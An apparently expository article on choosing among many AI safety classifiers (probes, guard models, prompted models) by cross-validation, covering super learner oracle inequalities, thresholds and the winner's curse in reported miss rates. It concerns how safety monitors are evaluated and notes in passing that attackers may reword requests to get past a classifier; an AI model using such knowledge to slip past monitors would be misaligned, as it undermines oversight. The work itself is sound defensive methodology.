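# Cross-validated selection among many safety classifiers: what super-learner oracle bounds guarantee and when they fail

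## The choice among candidate classifiers and the terms used to judge it

Cross-validated selection is a statistical method for choosing one prediction rule from many candidates. It tests each candidate on data outside that candidate's training set and selects the one with the lowest average error. In the 2000s, the biostatistician Mark van der Laan and co-workers developed a theory of this procedure and named it the super learner. Teams that build safety classifiers for AI systems follow much the same procedure, usually without using that name.

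Suppose an evaluation team must deploy one classifier to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. It has 200 candidates and 2,000 conversations held out from training, of which reviewers have labelled 100 harmful and 1,900 harmless. The team scores every candidate on all the conversations and deploys the one with the best score. A team can easily end up with 200 candidates. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each of their designs from 100 random seeds (the numbers that fix a network's starting point) and kept the seed that did best on validation data. Two designs trained this way would produce 200 candidates.

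### What a safety classifier is

A safety classifier separates safe from unsafe content in some area of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. It runs alongside a language model and checks what users ask, what the model answers, or both. The operator decides what happens when the classifier flags something. The system may refuse to answer or hand the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with biology questions put to its model Claude Fable 5.

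A prompted language model is the simplest kind of classifier to set up. An engineer writes a detection prompt, appends the conversation and reads the model's verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar approach that uses open models trained to judge content against any written policy they are given, so the policy can be changed by editing its text, without retraining. These models use more computing time, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate.

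Such a trained classifier is often a guard model, a language model fine-tuned on labelled safe and unsafe examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic built theirs by training small Claude models on synthetic conversations. A guard model needs its own full pass over the text. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) puts the time for this pass at 50 to 90 milliseconds on a single graphics card for public guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

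A probe avoids most of this overhead. It is a small model, sometimes just a weighted sum, that takes as input the internal activations of the language model being monitored. The language model already computes these activations when it processes the conversation, so a probe that reuses them adds only about 4 milliseconds in the same benchmark. Training a probe also takes little compute, so a team can have a hundred of them. Operators also combine classifier types. In a cascade, a probe screens all the traffic and passes only the doubtful cases to a larger model.

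### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

Most probes and guard models put out a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the system acts. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, a probe raises the alarm when

$$\sigma(f(X)+b) > \tau,$$

where $X$ stands for the activations, $f(X)+b$ is the probe's raw output, $\sigma$ squeezes that output into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations and flags more harmless ones. The share of harmful inputs that get through is the *miss rate*, or false negative rate. The share of harmless inputs that trigger an alarm is the *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate.

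Developers balance false alarms against misses in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their guard models so that each system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot traffic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in cybersecurity, where the classifiers block many requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. Kramár and colleagues weighted each type of error and picked the threshold with the lowest weighted average on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions that look like attacks.

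Moving a classifier's threshold reduces either false positives or misses but increases the other. Reducing both takes a better classifier, which is why it helps to try many. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier with more detailed rules for benign questions cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The company checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful content but gave no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from better discrimination and how much from a more permissive boundary.

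A *candidate* is a classifier with a fixed training recipe, random seed and threshold. One trained probe with ten possible thresholds counts as ten candidates. The *library* is the set of $K$ candidates the team chooses from, here with $K = 200$.

### Loss, risk and the oracle

The team ranks candidates by their average *loss*. The loss is a penalty for each conversation that depends on the true label and the classifier's decision. The choice of penalty can change the winner. Suppose candidate A misses 12 of the 100 harmful conversations and flags 19 of the 1,900 harmless ones, while candidate B misses 20 and flags 5. If every mistake has a penalty of 1, A's average loss is 31/2,000, or 1.55%, and B wins with 25/2,000, or 1.25%. If a miss has a penalty of 1 and a false alarm 0.2, A's average loss falls to 0.79% against B's 1.05%, and A wins. With equal penalties, even a classifier that never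 flags anything has an average loss of only 5%.

The *risk* of a candidate is its expected loss on new data from a stated distribution. Write $Y$ for the label of a conversation, $X$ for its content, $\psi_k$ for candidate $k$ and $L$ for the loss. Then

$$R(\psi_k) = E\big[L(Y, \psi_k(X))\big].$$

Nobody can compute this expectation, since it runs over all the conversations the distribution could produce. What the team has is the *held-out risk*, the average loss over its $n = 2{,}000$ labelled conversations:

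$$\hat R(\psi_k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(Y_i, \psi_k(X_i)).$$

A candidate's measured error can differ substantially from its true error, especially when there are few harmful examples. For example, a candidate that misses 10% of harmful conversations overall will usually miss between 4 and 16 in a random sample of 100 harmful conversations.

The *oracle* is the candidate in the library with the lowest true risk. It is a benchmark that nobody can observe, because finding it would require knowing the data distribution. The oracle is limited to the candidates in the library, so if all 200 fail on conversations in Finnish, it does too.

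### Cross-validation and the super learner

The team in the example trained its candidates on other data, so it can score them on all 2,000 conversations directly. A team with no other labelled data has to use the same conversations for training and for scoring, and V-fold cross-validation lets it do so without ever scoring a candidate on its own training examples. van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, build their method on it. The version that picks a single winner, the *discrete super learner*, runs as follows:

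1. Fix the library and the loss.
2. Divide the $n$ conversations into $V$ folds of nearly equal size.
3. Set one fold aside, train every candidate on the remaining folds, and compute each candidate's average loss on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, and average each candidate's $V$ results. This average is its cross-validated risk.
5. Select the candidate with the lowest cross-validated risk and train it once more on all the data.

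With ten folds, each round trains on 1,800 conversations and scores on 200. For 200 candidates that makes 2,000 training runs, which takes little compute for linear probes but is often infeasible for guard models. Teams therefore often use a single held-out set, which is the same procedure with one split instead of $V$. After a single split, a team can deploy the network it scored, whereas after cross-validation it retrains the selected recipe on all the data. A random seed that happened to give good results on nine tenths of the data may not do so on the full set.

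*Practical considerations for specifying a super learner* (Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues, 2022) gives advice on choosing the folds. The number of folds, $V$, is usually between 2 and 20. More folds mean larger training sets, so the scores are closer to those of a candidate trained on all the data, but they also tend to make the scores more variable. When one class is rare, each fold should have the same share of it. If the example data were split at random into ten folds, each would contain 10 harmful conversations on average, but some would probably have 6 and others 14. Stratifying the folds puts 10 in each. Related conversations, such as several from one user, must go into the same fold, or the team will score a candidate on near-copies of its training data.

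The same guide gives a rule of thumb for how much information a dataset with a rare class contains. The effective sample size is the smaller of $n$ and five times the number of rare cases. For the 2,000 conversations, this is $\min(2{,}000,\ 5 \times 100) = 500$. The rule is a heuristic for setting up the procedure, not part of the theory, but it reflects the fact that 1,900 harmless examples cannot make up for having only 100 harmful ones.

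The *ensemble super learner* does not have to settle on one candidate. It keeps the predictions that each candidate made for the folds it had not trained on and arranges them in a table with $n$ rows and $K$ columns. It then searches for the weights that give the combined prediction the lowest cross-validated risk. In the standard form, which Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez (2026), in *Super Learner*, set out with code, the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Every candidate then trains again on the full data, and the final prediction for a new conversation is

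$$\hat\psi_{SL}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat\alpha_k \hat\psi_k(x),$$

with $\hat\alpha_k$ as the weight of candidate $k$. An alarm still needs a threshold on this combined score.

Combining candidates can predict better than using the best one alone when they make different mistakes. In one simulation by van der Laan and colleagues, with 200 training observations and six candidates, the best single candidate had 43% of the squared error of ordinary linear regression, and the ensemble had 22%. On a real dataset of 442 diabetes patients, the ensemble tied with the best candidate. The ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every candidate with a positive weight must process every conversation. Phillips and colleagues suggest entering the ensemble as one more candidate in a discrete super learner, which selects it only if it has the best cross-validated score.

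### Was the choice good, and is the winner's score true?

Once the team has its winner, it faces two questions, which Dudoit and van der Laan (2003) treat as separate problems in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validated Risk Estimation in Estimator Selection and Performance Assessment*. The first is how much worse the selected candidate is than the oracle. This gap in true risk is the *selection regret*, and an *oracle inequality* bounds it from above. In *Oracle inequalities for multi-fold cross validation*, van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006) proved one whose error term typically grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

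The other question is whether the team can report the winner's held-out score as its true performance, for example a 4% miss rate if the selected classifier missed 4 of the 100 harmful conversations. The winner's *optimism* is its true risk minus its held-out risk. It tends to be positive because the team picked the winner for its low held-out risk.

This tendency is called the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces it to three oil company engineers who argued in 1971 that the firm that wins a drilling lease tends to be one that overestimated the oil. The same happens when people pick the best-scoring model, and Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that the bias is worst when many candidates are close to first place.

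A small regret does not imply a small optimism, so a good choice does not vouch for the number printed beside it. The guarantee about the choice also depends on conditions that the team has to check for itself:

- Nobody shaped the candidates with the held-out data in view. An engineer who reads the winner's mistakes, rewrites the detection prompt and scores it again on the same 2,000 conversations has broken this condition.
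- The held-out conversations are independent draws from one distribution. If the 100 harmful ones are really 10 attacks in 10 wordings each, the team has something closer to 10 harmful examples than 100.
- The score is an average of losses, one for each conversation, and no single loss can exceed a fixed limit. Penalties of 1 for a miss and 0.2 for a false alarm qualify. The logarithmic loss common in training does not unless someone caps it, because one confident mistake can cost an unlimited amount. The area under the ROC curve, a popular measure of how well a score ranks harmful above harmless inputs, is an average over pairs of conversations and falls outside the basic result.
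- The classifier will meet the same distribution in use. Here the example is already in trouble, since one in twenty of its conversations is harmful. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic; if one in twenty of those exchanges had been harmful, it would have missed at least 99% of them. Harmful requests are presumably far rarer than that in real traffic, and a team that averages its losses over an enriched test set has to reweight them before the average describes the deployed system.

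## What the oracle inequality for cross-validated selection proves

If all four conditions hold, Theorem 2.3 of van der Vaart and colleagues bounds the selection regret. The winner's true risk, averaged over the datasets a team could draw, is at most slightly more than the oracle's, plus a remainder that shrinks as the test set grows. The bound holds for any kind of candidate, including probes, guard models and prompts, whether well or badly trained.

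### The theorem

Write $\hat k$ for the candidate with the lowest held-out risk and $\tilde k$ for the oracle. For every $\delta > 0$ and every $p$ from 1 to 2,

$$E\,R(\psi_{\hat k}) \le (1+2\delta)\,E\,R(\psi_{\tilde k}) + (1+\delta)\,\frac{16\,\log(1+K)}{n_1^{1/p}}\,\sup_{\psi}\left[\frac{M(\psi)}{n_1^{1-1/p}} + \left(\frac{v(\psi)}{R(\psi)^{2-p}}\right)^{1/p}\left(\frac{1+\delta}{\delta}\right)^{2/p-1}\right].$$

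- $E$ is the average over all the datasets the team could have drawn. With several folds, $R$ is also an average over the folds.
- $K$ is the number of candidates, and $n_1$ is the number of conversations in one test set. A team that scores finished candidates on all 2,000 conversations has $n_1 = 2{,}000$. With ten-fold cross-validation, $n_1 = 200$.
- $\delta$ and $p$ are not settings of the procedure. The inequality holds for all their permitted values, so one can choose the values that make the right-hand side smallest.
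- $M(\psi)$ and $v(\psi)$ measure how large and how variable the loss of a classifier $\psi$ is. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then $M = 1$ and $v = 1.5\,E[L^2]$ will do.
- The supremum is the largest value of the bracket over all the classifiers that training could produce.

Subtracting the oracle's risk from both sides shows that the expected selection regret is at most the remainder plus $2\delta$ times the oracle's risk.

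### From the winner's score to the bound

The proof is easiest to follow for finished candidates, one held-out set of $n$ conversations, a loss between 0 and 1, and $\delta = 0$. It starts from the definition of the winner, whose held-out risk is no higher than the oracle's:

$$\hat R(\psi_{\hat k}) \le \hat R(\psi_{\tilde k}).$$

Nothing else about the selection enters the proof. The next step replaces held-out risks with true risks. Adding and subtracting the true risk of each candidate gives

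$$R(\psi_{\hat k}) - R(\psi_{\tilde k}) \le \big[R(\psi_{\hat k}) - \hat R(\psi_{\hat k})\big] + \big[\hat R(\psi_{\tilde k}) - R(\psi_{\tilde k})\big].$$

The left-hand side is the regret, and the right-hand side contains the winner's optimism and the error in the oracle's score. That error averages to zero because the choice of oracle does not depend on the held-out data, so in this setting the expected regret is at most the winner's expected optimism. The optimism does not average to zero, because the winner was selected for its good score on the same data (the winner's curse).

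It remains to bound the optimism. Nobody knows in advance which candidate will win, so the proof bounds the largest gap $R(\psi_k) - \hat R(\psi_k)$ among all $K$ candidates. For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, gives

$$P\big(R(\psi_k) - \hat R(\psi_k) > t\big) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The probability that at least one of $K$ candidates has such a gap is at most $K$ times as large. Because the exponential falls so fast, a slightly larger $t$ makes up for a much larger $K$. The product $K e^{-2nt^2}$ drops to 1 at $t = \sqrt{\log K/(2n)}$ and soon becomes negligible beyond that. A slightly more careful version of the argument shows that the expected largest gap is no greater than this value, and so

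$$E\big[R(\psi_{\hat k}) - R(\psi_{\tilde k})\big] \le \sqrt{\frac{\log K}{2n}}.$$

This is where the logarithm comes from. Going from 200 candidates to 40,000 doubles $\log K$ and raises the bound by 41%.

A maximal inequality bounds the largest of many random deviations. The one that van der Vaart and colleagues use also covers variable and unbounded losses, and they apply it to the errors of both the winner and the oracle, because with several folds the oracle can depend on the data too. This generality makes the constants large. With equal penalties and no restriction on the classifiers, the theorem's remainder at $\delta = 0$ for the team's 200 candidates and 2,000 conversations exceeds 1, the largest possible loss. The theorem is more useful for showing how regret scales with $K$ and $n_1$ than for computing the size of the regret.

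### How a larger factor gives a smaller remainder

At $\delta = 0$ the remainder shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_1}$, so cutting it in half takes four times as many conversations. With a positive $\delta$ it can shrink like $1/n_1$. To see why, rewrite the starting inequality as

$$\begin{aligned} R(\psi_{\hat k}) \le (1+2\delta)\,R(\psi_{\tilde k}) &+ \big[(1+\delta)\big(R(\psi_{\hat k}) - \hat R(\psi_{\hat k})\big) - \delta R(\psi_{\hat k})\big] \\ &+ \big[(1+\delta)\big(\hat R(\psi_{\tilde k}) - R(\psi_{\tilde k})\big) - \delta R(\psi_{\tilde k})\big]. \end{aligned}$$

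Multiplying out the right-hand side gives $R(\psi_{\hat k})$ plus $(1+\delta)$ times the oracle's held-out risk minus the winner's. That difference is never negative. The rewritten form subtracts $\delta$ times each candidate's risk from that candidate's error.

The deduction helps if candidates with low risk also have scores with little noise. Suppose the variance of a candidate's loss is at most $C$ times its risk $R$. The largest error among $K$ such candidates is then roughly $\sqrt{CR\log K/n_1}$, which grows with the square root of $R$, while the deduction grows in proportion to $R$. With $a = \sqrt{C\log K/n_1}$, the most that can be left over is

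$$\max_R \big(a\sqrt{R} - \delta R\big) = \frac{a^2}{4\delta} = \frac{C\log K}{4\,\delta\, n_1}.$$

The remainder's denominator now contains $n_1$ instead of $\sqrt{n_1}$, but it also contains $\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ brings the factor $1+2\delta$ closer to 1 but makes the remainder larger.

Any loss between 0 and 1 meets this variance condition, because $L^2 \le L$ and so $v = 1.5\,E[L^2]$ is at most $1.5\,R$. The theorem with $p = 1$ then becomes

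$$E\,R(\psi_{\hat k}) \le (1+2\delta)\,E\,R(\psi_{\tilde k}) + (1+\delta)\,\frac{16\log(1+K)}{n_1}\left[1 + \frac{1.5\,(1+\delta)}{\delta}\right].$$

The best $\delta$ depends on the oracle's risk $R$. If $R$ is close to zero, $2\delta R$ is negligible, so $\delta$ can stay large and the bound on the regret is of order $\log K/n_1$. Otherwise the best $\delta$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\log K/(n_1 R)}$, and the bound is of order $\sqrt{R\log K/n_1}$, which is the slow rate multiplied by $\sqrt{R}$. A library with at least one very good classifier therefore has a much better guarantee than one of the same size whose best classifier is mediocre.

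The exact condition on the loss uses what van der Vaart and colleagues call Bernstein pairs. The numbers $M(\psi)$ and $v(\psi)$ form such a pair if

$$M^2\, E\left[e^{|L|/M} - 1 - \frac{|L|}{M}\right] \le \frac{v}{2}.$$

When the exponential is expanded, the leading term in the brackets is $L^2/(2M^2)$, so $v$ must be at least the mean squared loss. The loss can occasionally exceed $M$, or even be unbounded, but the higher terms are small only if losses far above $M$ are exponentially rare. Clipping all predicted probabilities at 0.001 and 0.999 caps the logarithmic loss at 6.9, so $M = 6.9$ is sufficient.

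The supremum in the theorem is finite only if $v(\psi)$ is at most a constant times $R(\psi)^{2-p}$. With $p = 2$, the variance only has to be bounded, and the remainder is of order $1/\sqrt{n_1}$. With $p = 1$, the variance has to go to zero as the risk does, and the remainder is of order $1/n_1$.

### Measuring risk from the best possible classifier

A factor of $1+2\delta$ on the oracle's whole risk can add a lot to the bound if part of that risk is unavoidable, for example because reviewers disagree about the labels. The theorem also applies after subtracting the best possible classifier's loss on each conversation. Subtracting it changes every candidate's held-out risk by the same amount, so the winner stays the same and the team does not need to know that classifier. $R$ then stands for the *excess risk*, the risk above the lowest that any classifier could reach. The factor now applies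 only to the avoidable part, but the variance condition becomes harder to meet, because the difference between two losses can vary a lot even when its mean is close to zero.

For squared error the condition still holds, as Dudoit and van der Laan show. Suppose candidate $k$ predicts a probability $\psi_k(X)$ that a conversation is harmful, and the true probability is $\psi_0(X)$. The difference between the candidate's loss and the lowest possible one is

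$$(Y-\psi_k)^2 - (Y-\psi_0)^2 = (\psi_0-\psi_k)(2Y-\psi_k-\psi_0).$$

The squared error of $\psi_k$ minus that of $\psi_0$ is $(\psi_0-\psi_k)(2Y-\psi_k-\psi_0)$, which has mean $E[(\psi_0-\psi_k)^2]$. With labels of 0 or 1 and predictions between them, the second factor lies between −2 and 2, so the mean square of the difference is at most four times its mean. Dudoit and van der Laan use this bound to obtain a remainder of order $\log K/n_1$ for squared error. For bounded losses in general, they prove a remainder of order $\log K/\sqrt{n_1}$.

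A team could thus get the faster rate by ranking its probes on the squared error of their predicted probabilities, but the guarantee would then cover squared error, not misses or false alarms. This difference can matter, as a simulation in *Quantile Super Learning for independent and online settings* (Susmann and Chambaz, 2023) shows. Its super learner predicts quantiles, the values that an outcome stays below with a given probability, and it had the lowest loss, or tied for it, at every quantile and sample size tested. But at the largest sample size, intervals built from its quantiles and meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained only 73%, while those from plain quantile regression, one of the candidates, contained 79.9%.

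### Ambiguous labels and Tsybakov's condition

When a classifier either flags or passes each conversation and every mistake has a penalty of 1, the excess risk is its error rate minus that of the *Bayes classifier*, which has the lowest possible error rate. The Bayes classifier flags a conversation with content $x$ if the probability $\eta(x)$ that its label is "harmful" is at least one half.

Conversations with $\eta(x)$ close to one half make candidates hard to compare. Suppose 55% of reviewers would label questions about how a published exploit works as harmful. The Bayes classifier flags these questions and is wrong 45% of the time. A candidate that lets them through is wrong 55% of the time, so its excess risk on them is 0.10. Exactly one of the two classifiers is wrong on each question, so the difference in their losses is always 1 or −1. This difference has a mean of 0.10 and a standard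 deviation of almost 1, so the noise is much larger than the signal. If 95% of reviewers would label the questions harmful, the difference would still be 1 or −1 on each question, but the excess risk would be 0.90.

Tsybakov's condition, named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov, limits how common such cases can be. Write $d(\psi,\psi_0)$ for the share of conversations on which a classifier $\psi$ and the Bayes classifier $\psi_0$ disagree. The condition is that for some $D > 0$ and $\gamma \ge 1$, every classifier has an excess risk of at least

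$$R(\psi) \ge D\, d(\psi,\psi_0)^{\gamma}.$$

A classifier that often disagrees with the Bayes classifier must then also have a noticeably higher risk. Under this condition, Corollary 6.2 of van der Vaart and colleagues gives, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$E\,R(\psi_{\hat k}) \le (1+2\delta)\,\inf_k E\,R(\psi_k) + (1+\delta)\,\frac{16\,\log(1+K)}{n_1^{\gamma/(2\gamma-1)}}\left[1 + e\left(\frac{1+\delta}{\delta D}\right)^{1/(2\gamma-1)}\right].$$

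Every $R$ in this formula is an excess over the Bayes classifier, which may be far better than anything in the library. The exponent of $n_1$ depends on how many conversations are ambiguous:

| Conversations with $\eta(x)$ near one half | $\gamma$ | Order of the remainder, apart from $\log K$ |
|---|---|---|
| None within some fixed distance | 1 | $n_1^{-1}$ |
| Share within distance $t$ at most proportional to $t$ | 2 | $n_1^{-2/3}$ |
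| No restriction | $\infty$ | $n_1^{-1/2}$ |

A team cannot estimate $\gamma$ from its data if each conversation has only one label, but labels from several reviewers would give a rough idea of it. Cyberattack classifiers probably do not belong in the top row, since legitimate security work and attacks can involve the same questions. The corollary also assumes equal penalties. If the penalty is 1 for a miss and 0.2 for a false alarm, the best classifier flags every conversation with a probability of harm above one sixth, and the same argument works with one sixth in place of one half. The difficult conversations are then those that most reviewers consider harmless but a sizeable minority does not.

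The remainder in the corollary shrinks faster than the typical error of a classifier trained on the same data, so in large samples selection adds little to the error that remains after training. This comparison assumes the test set is a fixed fraction of all the data. If a team trains on a very large synthetic dataset and holds out 2,000 real conversations, its selection error can easily be larger than the difference more training would make.

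### Libraries that grow with the data

Teams with more data tend to try more candidates. The theory allows this as long as $K$ grows no faster than some power of $n$. If $K = n^a$, then $\log K = a \log n$, and the remainder at a fixed $\delta$ is of order $\log(n)/n$ where the fast rate applies. With $n = 2{,}000$ conversations, $\log K$ is 5.3 for 200 candidates and 15.2 for $n^2$, or 4 million, candidates.

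A bound with a fixed $\delta$ leaves the winner's excess risk up to $1+2\delta$ times the oracle's, even with unlimited data. To remove this factor, one lets $\delta$ shrink as $n$ grows. Let $r_n$ be the oracle's expected excess risk. Dividing the inequality by $r_n$ gives, for some constant $C$ and any $\delta$ up to 1,

$$\frac{E\,R(\psi_{\hat k})}{r_n} \le 1 + 2\delta + \frac{C\log K}{\delta\, n\, r_n}.$$

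With $\delta = \sqrt{\log K/(n r_n)}$, both terms after the 1 are proportional to that square root, so they vanish if $n r_n/\log K$ goes to infinity. For a library of polynomial size, the oracle's excess risk therefore has to shrink more slowly than $\log(n)/n$. *Three Routes to One Answer* (Karim, 2026), a tutorial for applied researchers, states the same condition. When this condition holds, the winner and the oracle are *asymptotically equivalent*, meaning that the ratio of their expected excess risks approaches 1. With the slower remainder for general bounded losses, the oracle's excess risk has to shrink more slowly than $\log(n)/\sqrt n$, which rules out many more cases.

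The condition fails when the library contains a very good candidate, such as a simple model with exactly the right form, whose excess risk typically falls like $1/n$. *The joint survival super learner* (2024) derives what happens with and without such a candidate, for a method that predicts the time until an event. If the best candidate's error falls like $1/n$, the bound for the selected model is of order $\log(n)/n$, so selection may add a logarithmic factor. If the best candidate's error falls more slowly, the selected model's error falls at the same rate. In simulations with three candidates, the selected model came close to the oracle except in small samples.

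A poor library easily meets the condition. If all its candidates fail on Finnish, $n r_n$ grows without limit, and the selected classifier becomes equivalent to an oracle that also fails on Finnish.

The theorem gives no useful bound for some very large libraries. Suppose a layer of a language model has 4,096 activations and a team wants to consider a probe for every possible subset of them. With $D$ activations there are $2^D$ subsets, so $\log K = D\log 2$, or about 2,839 here. Dividing that by 2,000 conversations already gives more than 1, which makes the bound worthless. If the team allows only probes with at most three activations, there are no more than $4{,}096^3$ of them, and $\log K$ is at most about 25. van der Vaart and colleagues give a similar example of estimating a vector with $D$ coordinates, many of them possibly zero. Their inequality for that problem contains the square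 of the logarithm, so the remainder for all subsets is of order $D^2/n$.

Other methods can handle all subsets because they use the similarity between classifiers whose subsets share many features. One method penalises larger subsets, and another cross-validates twice. *Conditional Super Learner* (2019) contains an inequality for the second method, where an inner round of cross-validation picks the best member of each family of candidates and an outer round picks the family. The inner remainder depends on the size of one family at a time, and the outer remainder depends only on the number of families. A large family of complicated probes therefore does not weaken the guarantee relative to a small family of simple ones. The result assumes that training on more data does not make the inner winners worse on average.

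### Which oracle, and on which average

In cross-validation, the theorem compares classifiers trained on the training folds. With ten folds, both the oracle and the selected classifier in the theorem have trained on 1,800 conversations, while the team deploys a classifier trained on all 2,000. Dudoit and van der Laan show that this difference in training size stops mattering in the limit if the test share shrinks to zero, the number of test conversations still grows faster than $\log K$, and the oracle's excess risk is about the same at both training sizes. Their result does not cover a recipe that becomes much better or worse with slightly more data. With a single held-out set, the problem does not arise if the team deploys the same network it scored.

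Using more folds weakens the bound. Each test set has $n_1 = n/V$ conversations, so a remainder of order $1/n_1$ grows in proportion to the number of folds $V$, and the bound in *The joint survival super learner* includes the number of folds as an explicit factor. This dependence is probably too pessimistic, because the proof treats each fold separately and does not account for the noise that averaging over folds cancels. Dudoit and van der Laan found in practice that averaging over several splits can make the selection much less sensitive to the size of the test sets. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the extreme case, each test set has a single conversation, so $n_1 = 1$ and the remainder does not shrink however much data the team has. These proofs therefore do not guarantee that leave-one-out selection works well, although it may.

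The bound is also an average over datasets, and a team has only one. Regret is never negative, so the probability that it exceeds ten times its expected value is at most one in ten. For finished candidates and a loss between 0 and 1, the argument with Hoeffding's inequality gives a much stronger statement about a single dataset:

$$P\big(R(\psi_{\hat k}) - R(\psi_{\tilde k}) > 2t\big) \le (K+1)\,e^{-2nt^2}.$$

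None of these bounds accounts for similarities among the candidates. A hundred seeds of one probe design will tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores are too high or too low together, and the largest error in those scores is smaller than it would be for a hundred unrelated classifiers. The effect is even clearer when the candidates are one probe at different thresholds. The probe's measured miss rate, as a function of its threshold, is an empirical distribution function, and its largest distance from the true one is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of harmful examples, whether the team tries ten thresholds or a million. Van der Vaart and colleagues point out that bounds that account for such similarities need not grow with $K$ at all, but offer little gain when the candidates are very different.

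### Weighted combinations

The ensemble super learner chooses among infinitely many weightings, so a bound with $\log K$ does not apply to it directly. Susmann and Chambaz therefore allow only a finite set of weightings and treat each as one candidate in a discrete super learner. With three candidates and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 weightings. With 200 candidates there are about $3.5 \times 10^{16}$, so $\log K$ is 38, compared with 5.3 for choosing a single candidate. Steps of 0.01 raise it to about 190.

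The number of weightings can grow exponentially with the number of candidates. Wu and Benkeser (2022), in *A Huber loss-based super learner with applications to healthcare expenditures*, note that the usual condition of polynomial growth therefore allows far fewer candidates in an ensemble than in a discrete super learner. But the ensemble has a stronger benchmark, because its oracle is the best weighting on the grid. This oracle is at least as good as the best single candidate if the grid includes the weightings that put all the weight on one candidate.

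Common software does not search a grid of weights. Karim explains that the default method in the R package SuperLearner finds the best non-negative weights, then rescales them to add up to 1. The rescaled weights generally do not have the lowest cross-validated risk among non-negative weights that add up to 1. The oracle result extends to an exact search over all weights of that kind only as the limit of finer and finer grids, and it does not directly cover the rescaled weights.

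### Origins and extensions

van der Vaart and colleagues trace the first inequalities of this type for cross-validation to a 2001 book by Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi, a 2002 book by László Györfi and co-authors, and the work of Dudoit and van der Laan. The proof by Györfi and his co-authors was for squared error and a single split. Dudoit and van der Laan extended it to averages over many splits and added the result for general bounded losses. A companion paper by the same two authors in 2003 covered censored data, where some outcomes are only partly known, as when a patient leaves a study early. The 2006 theorem then brought in losses without an upper limit and classification under Tsybakov's condition. In 2012, Guillaume Lecué and Charles Mitchell proved further oracle inequalities for cross-validation and related procedures, some of them for convex risks.

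When the size of the loss differs greatly between classifiers, van der Vaart and colleagues add a penalty $\lambda(\psi)/n$ to the held-out risk of each classifier $\psi$ before selecting, where $\lambda(\psi)$ is larger for classifiers whose risk is harder to estimate. If $\lambda(\psi)$ is at least $M(\psi)^2$, the bound no longer needs a single $M$ for all classifiers. The remainder then contains the square of $\log(1+K)$, and the penalised procedure may select a different classifier from plain cross-validation.

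Wu and Benkeser change the loss to the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few extreme medical bills have less influence on the choice. Their theorem still assumes that outcomes and predictions have an upper limit, and its remainder is of order $\log(n)/\sqrt n$.

Another extension drops the assumption of independent data. Susmann and Chambaz consider observations that arrive in batches over time, as labelled chatbot traffic does. They train each candidate on all the data so far and score it on the next batch. For quantile prediction, they prove a remainder of order $\log(\log t)/\sqrt t$ once the number of time steps $t$ is large enough. The proof requires several assumptions that are unnecessary when the data are independent. One concerns how much probability lies close to the quantile, much as Tsybakov's condition concerns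 conversations close to the decision boundary. Another is that the same function predicts best at every time step. Attackers who change their wording to get past a classifier could easily violate this assumption.

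## Why a nearly optimal choice still carries an overstated score

The winner's held-out risk is too low on average, even when selection regret is small. This bias occurs even under ideal conditions, where a team scores finished candidates on one held-out set of $n$ independent conversations and nobody changes the candidates after seeing results. The bias has two parts, and the oracle inequality bounds only one of them.

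### Regret plus margin

To separate the parts, take the winner's optimism and add and subtract the oracle's true risk and its held-out risk:

$$\begin{aligned} R(\psi_{\hat k}) - \hat R(\psi_{\hat k}) = {} & \big[R(\psi_{\hat k}) - R(\psi_{\tilde k})\big] + \big[\hat R(\psi_{\tilde k}) - \hat R(\psi_{\hat k})\big] \\ & + \big[R(\psi_{\tilde k}) - \hat R(\psi_{\tilde k})\big]. \end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is the selection regret. The second is the *margin*, the amount by which the winner beat the oracle on the held-out data. The third is the error in the oracle's own score, which averages to zero, as in the proof of the oracle inequality. Therefore

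$$E[\text{optimism}] = E[\text{regret}] + E[\text{margin}].$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, since no candidate has a lower true risk than the oracle and none has a lower held-out risk than the winner. The expected optimism is zero only if the oracle wins or ties for first on every dataset. That proof drops the margin because it is at least zero, so the bound does not depend on how large the margin is.

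### Two hundred equal candidates

Suppose all 200 candidates have a true error rate of 5%, they make their mistakes independently, and every mistake has a penalty of 1. Any choice is then optimal, so the regret is zero. On 2,000 conversations, each candidate makes 100 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 9.7$. The lowest of 200 such counts is typically about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, or roughly 74 mistakes. The winner therefore shows an error rate of about 3.7%, and the whole difference of 1.3 percentage points from its true rate is margin.

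The usual 95% confidence interval around the winner's score does not account for the selection. In this example, it would contain the true value of 5% in only about one dataset in a thousand.

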